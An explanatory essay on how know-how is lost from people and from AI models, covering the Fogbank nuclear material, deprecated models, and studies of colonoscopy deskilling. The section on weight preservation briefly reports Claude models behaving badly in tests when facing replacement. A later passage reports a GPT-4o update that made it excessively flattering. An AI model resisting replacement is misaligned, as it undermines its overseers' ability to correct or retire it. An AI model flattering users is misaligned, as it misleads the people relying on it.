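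In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, pooling has the opposite effect when people share what they have learned. Larger communities that share general knowledge are always better off, and they can tolerate more accurate AI before their knowledge collapses. The forty hospitals could use their records to circulate what nurses at each hospital have found out about, say, chest pain in young women, which would give the others more to work with. Or they could have the AI assign each patient's level, which would give nurses less reason to think about it. Many real systems would do both, and in that case knowledge still declines if AI improves sharing too slowly to make up for the lost effort. If AI can also make discoveries without people, knowledge falls to a low level but not to zero.

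The paper has no data, and the trap depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, which nobody seems to have measured for nurses or anyone else in this setting. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) makes this criticism. It also objects that the model fixes in advance what counts as general knowledge and assumes that AI can't produce any, that people have made similar predictions about earlier technologies, and that limiting AI's accuracy is politically unrealistic. The objection that AI can't produce general knowledge in the model applies mainly to the basic version, since the extended one lets AI add knowledge of its own.

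There is partial evidence of the mechanism. The same paper cites a 25 percent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. As a result, fewer of their solutions end up where strangers, or the developers of the next model, can find them. Programmers don't necessarily know less, because some of the missing posts may be routine questions that other people had already answered many times.

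Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the paper represents people as identical generations that each make one choice about effort and never overlap, so nobody old is around to teach anybody young. Robbins argues that including such a person would change the results about when knowledge collapses. The objection fits the emergency department well. An experienced nurse still knows how a heart attack looks after the model arrives, and she can make a trainee commit to a level before he sees the model's answer, even if he wouldn't have done so on his own. But she can do that only while the hospital employs her, and a head office that believes it has captured her know-how may see less reason to keep her.

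## Which is easier to lose, know-how in weights or know-how in heads?

A head office that stops training nurses because it has a model is relying on the model to last. People have lost skills throughout history, and in a few cases sociologists and auditors have recorded how. Models have a much shorter history, but companies have already withdrawn several that their customers depended on.

### Uninventing the bomb

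*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that a country could forget how to make nuclear weapons even though the physics is in textbooks. On this account, much of the design skill exists only in designers, who pass it on by working with younger ones. If design stopped and nobody learned from the last generation, a country that wanted the weapons again would come closer to reinventing them than copying them.

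The first bomb took far more of this skill than its inventors expected. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that the physicists thought the hard part would be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work the physicists had underestimated.

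Copying the bomb was slow too. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet scientists didn't test a close copy until 1949, four years after the original was tested. The whole American project had taken about three years. The comparison is loose because the Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build reactors, which would have been slow however much know-how it had.

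MacKenzie and Spinardi also worried that know-how could be lost without disarmament. The United States had stopped testing its nuclear weapons in 1992, and the designers who had taken a weapon all the way to a full test would grow old and leave. Somebody would still have to decide whether the changes in an ageing warhead mattered, and a complete set of drawings can't settle that. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, considers such forgetting desirable because the erosion of tacit knowledge helps make disarmament hard to reverse.

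The loss would never be total. A country starting again would have the textbooks, much better computers and the knowledge that a bomb can be built, which the first designers lacked.

### Making Fogbank again

The United States had a small version of this problem in 2000, when it began to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The work required a material code-named Fogbank, whose composition is still secret. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the agency in charge of the warheads no longer knew how to make Fogbank. The agency had kept few records of its 1980s process, and almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left. It had also dismantled the factory, apart from a pilot plant that could make small quantities for tests.

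The agency knew that this was one of its biggest risks, and it sensibly planned to build a new factory early enough to leave two years for practice, experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make. But the factory opened about a year late. The agency stopped funding the pilot plant in 2003, then paid for more work there in 2004, and that work showed that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the product. It dropped the substitute early on, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. A review of its previous warhead programme had already warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

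In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. It launched an emergency effort called Code Blue, which failed, and the first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008 instead of September 2007. The Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads while it waited. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went on fixing the production problems and $23 million on developing the substitute after all. The other $24 million kept the assembly plant in Texas on stand-by, which included keeping up the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble. (Some accounts give a total of $92 million, apparently by counting the substitute twice.)

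It isn't clear how much lost know-how was to blame for the delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns for fewer nuclear weapons, argued that the audit showed terrible management, not a lack of expertise. The agency also recovered, and said in answers the Center reproduced in 2009 that it had solved all the problems and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original. GAO concluded that the agency might have avoided the delay if it had followed its own plan, but that was a plan for relearning the process. Better managers would have finished sooner, but they would still have needed a new factory and years of practice.

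Los Alamos's 2009 article *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* traces the bad batches to a missing impurity, as does *Curating the Stockpile*, Nuclear Watch New Mexico's short note about the article. The raw materials now went through a cleaning step that the old process had lacked, which removed something that left an impurity in the finished material. Fogbank needed that impurity. The workers in the 1980s had apparently not known this, just as the laser builders had not known that their lead had to be short. If so, the agency could have brought back every retired worker and still not have learned about it. That part of the know-how was in the supply of raw materials, and it was lost when the process was improved by adding the cleaning step.

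### How a customer loses a model

Models are usually lost through deprecation, when a provider withdraws them from use. In March 2023 OpenAI told users of Codex, an early model for writing code, that it would withdraw the model in three days. (It has since reused the name for other products.) Around a hundred academic papers had relied on Codex, and nobody could have repeated their experiments without it. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept it available to them.

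When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o, until then the main model in ChatGPT, the same day. Many users complained that they had lost a model they knew how to work with, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Providers retire models mainly because each one they offer ties up expensive computers, so a model can disappear even though it still works well.

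A provider may also go out of business. Embodied, an American company, sold a $799 robot called Moxie that talked with children to help them practise social skills. In December 2024 it told owners that a funding round had fallen through and the robots would soon stop working. Moxie's language model ran on servers that the company could no longer pay for, so parents were left with an undamaged robot that couldn't hold a conversation. Embodied then worked on software that would let owners run Moxie from a computer at home, but most owners lacked the technical skill to use it.

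People can also lose access to know-how in weights when a company cancels a contract to supply its models. Cursor, a popular program for writing code, lets developers choose among several companies' models. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor in mid-August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that OpenAI couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the last day, the longest notice the contract provided for, and said Cursor would get none of its future models.

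The cut-off never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without naming a new cut-off date. The two companies made a new agreement on 2 December. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), OpenAI's models will stay in the program, now called Grok Build, and developers will also get the GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI has mentioned stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models but hasn't explained why it reversed its decision.

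The developers lost nothing in the end, but for three months they couldn't count on keeping a tool they used every day, because of a dispute they had no say in. They also had little legal protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that Europe's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider drops them.

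A customer can also lose a model without noticing if the provider changes it but keeps the name. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley gave GPT-4 the same questions in March and June 2023. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent, about what guessing would achieve, partly because the later version followed an instruction to work step by step less often. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI reversed it within days. A hospital that had tested its triage assistant in the spring would have been relying on tests of a different model by summer. Providers often let business customers fix a dated version, which solves the problem until they retire that version.

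In almost all of these cases, the weights presumably survived and customers only lost access to them. Researchers who needed Codex could complain to OpenAI and get it back, whereas the agency that needed Fogbank had no owner to appeal to. Lost access is easier to reverse than lost know-how, provided the owner is still in business and willing to restore it.

### What it takes to keep a model working

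The hospital that trained its own triage model doesn't depend on a provider, but it has to look after more than the file of weights. The file is the easiest part to keep, because a model with a million weights, stored at four bytes each, takes up four megabytes, and the hospital can make as many exact copies as it likes.

The weights are useless without the code that turns a patient into a row of numbers. Engineers commonly rescale each measurement before the model uses it:

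scaled value = (measurement − average) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose the average temperature in the training records was 37.0 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.8. A patient's temperature of 38.6 °C then goes into the model as 2.0. An engineer who has the weights but has lost the average and standard deviation can't convert a temperature into the right input.

The data fed to the model can also change. If the hospital buys a new records system that stores temperatures in Fahrenheit, a healthy patient at 98.6 goes in as 77, far outside anything in the training records. The levels are then nonsense, even though the weights haven't changed. Fogbank was much like this, in that a change in the raw materials spoiled a process that otherwise seemed right.

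The model also needs a computer to run on. The triage model would run on almost any machine, but a large open-weight model would not. The software that connects a model to its chips changes every few months, so somebody has to keep an old model compatible with new machines or keep old machines running.

Finally, the hospital needs people who can do triage themselves, so that they can tell when the model is wrong. Running the same test patients after every repair would show whether the system still behaves as it did, but not whether its triage levels are right for the patients who come in today. Likewise, the weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi studied could compare an old warhead with its drawings, but they needed experience to know which differences mattered.

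### Promises, deposits and downloads

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all the models it has released to the public, and of those it uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly for safety reasons, because Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. The promise is welcome because deleting a model's weights can't be undone, but it covers only storage and doesn't entitle anyone to use the models. Anthropic said that the cost and difficulty of keeping models available to the public grow roughly in proportion to their number. The promise also can't help a customer such as a hospital if Anthropic fails, when the customer would need it most.

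An escrow contract covers that case. The vendor deposits a copy with a neutral third party, who gives it to the customer if a specified event occurs, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. Software buyers have long used such contracts for source code, and the same arrangement could work for a triage model from a small company.

But if the contract releases the deposit only on bankruptcy, the hospital gets nothing when a solvent vendor drops the product. The deposit may be two versions old, or may contain the weights without the code for scaling temperatures. The hospital should have its own engineers rebuild a working system from the deposit while the vendor is still around to answer questions. A company like OpenAI seems very unlikely to deposit the weights of its best model for one hospital, since a leak would cost it far more than the contract is worth.

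Open weights give the best protection against a sudden withdrawal. Once the hospital has downloaded a model, its developer can't switch it off, and thousands of other people have copies. But no one has a duty to maintain the model, and the hospital must provide the computers and staff. Without the full training data, the hospital usually can't rebuild the model from scratch. If it trains the model further on its own records, it becomes the only holder of the version it uses.

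None of these arrangements keeps anyone in the hospital able to judge a patient.

### When the practitioners stop practising

The nurses do less ranking while the triage model does it. If their skill fades, the hospital loses both its replacement for the model and its means of checking it. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths such as adenomas, which can turn into cancer. In many clinics, an AI system now marks suspected growths on the video.

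Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. According to Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the centres then chose at random which colonoscopies to do with AI. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

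The study's 19 doctors were all experienced. Before AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients, so they may have missed them in about 39. Chance alone would seldom produce a drop that large (95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

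*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning that found no other direct evidence of deskilling, calls the result an early signal. It notes that the study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI. The patients and the season may have differed between the two periods. Three months is also short, and all the centres were in one country. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. About 76 colonoscopies per doctor is too few to show much about whether any particular doctor got worse.

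The drop may also have a cause other than lost skill. Somebody who has done colonoscopies for years is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to waiting for the marker on the screen and searched less carefully on days without it. This is no better for the patient, but inattention should be easier to reverse than forgetting.

The later study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) seems to fit this explanation. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres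 or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (more than 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors hardly changed. The inexperienced ones found more growths with AI, but almost none of that gain remained in the final phase once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors (the odds ratio was 1.03, where 1 means no change). The group's unadjusted average was higher because the three doctors who had found the fewest growths at the start did only 56 of the 476 colonoscopies in that phase.

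For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure of 0.69 is outside that range, so the Norwegian results count against a drop of that size, but they can't rule out a smaller one. Pedersen and colleagues planned the trial to detect a rise of five percentage points, so it could have missed a loss of two or three.

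The two studies might disagree because the Polish doctors were alternating between colonoscopies with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors stopped using it altogether. A doctor who knows the marker is gone permanently has good reason to look carefully again. This is a guess, and the Norwegian doctors also knew they were in a study, which could have made them more careful. But if the guess is right, a hospital is most at risk when staff use the model most days and occasionally have to work without it.

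Other evidence is also fairly reassuring. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked at six doctors working on their own after training and reports better results from those who had trained with AI. But six doctors are too few to settle the question, and studies of pupils and programmers have found that people who rely on AI while learning can end up knowing less.

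Colonoscopy is also a mild test of skill loss, because a doctor with an AI system still steers the camera, watches the screen and decides what to remove, and so practises most of the skill every day. A nurse whose model assigns every level would hardly practise her skill at all, and after some years she would be more like the staff who had last made Fogbank in the 1980s than like the Polish doctors. There don't seem to be any studies of people in her situation.

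### Slow loss and sudden loss

Suppose each of the chain's forty hospitals has one senior triage nurse, and each nurse has a 10 percent chance of leaving in any year. If the chain stops training successors, it will have about 36 nurses left after one year, 14 after ten and 5 after twenty. The chance that all forty leave in the same year is practically zero. Suppose instead that all the hospitals use one provider's model, which the provider has a 10 percent chance of withdrawing each year. Each hospital's yearly risk is the same as before, but all forty would lose the model on the same day, and the chance of that happening within ten years is about 65 percent.

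The nurses' departures are easier to cope with because the remaining nurses can train replacements. The departures are also easier to ignore. A chain that is down to 14 nurses still has somebody to ask about a difficult patient, so people may not notice the loss until the last few retire. Managers at the nuclear weapons agency had known for years that their Fogbank staff were leaving, and were still confident that the agency could make Fogbank again. When a provider withdraws a model, everyone finds out at once. Three days' notice of Codex's withdrawal was terrible for the researchers who used it, but it made them act.

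The chain can greatly reduce the risk of sudden loss by owning the weights and storing copies in several places, which no hospital can do with a nurse. A model restored from a good copy will give a patient the same level it would have given ten years earlier, but a nurse who comes back after ten years in an office has to practise again.

The drawback of an exact copy of a model is that it doesn't adapt when patients change. In the spring of 2020, emergency departments began to see Covid-19 patients who sat up and chatted despite dangerously low oxygen. A nurse who judged patients by how ill they looked would have misjudged the first few, heard about it from the ward and changed her approach within days. A model that relied on the oxygen reading might have ranked the same patients correctly from the start, but only by luck. Without retraining, it would have kept assessing a dry cough as it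 had the winter before.

Retraining the model requires new decisions by people who can do triage, so the chain has another reason to keep its nurses in practice. It could have them assign levels without the model one day a week and keep those records separate. The engineers would get decisions that the model hadn't influenced, and if the model were withdrawn, somebody on duty would have done the job by herself that week. Patients might do slightly worse on that day if the model is better than the nurse, and the chain would be paying for a skill it doesn't strictly need. The weapons agency paid $24 million to keep an assembly plant and its technicians ready during the year they waited for Fogbank.
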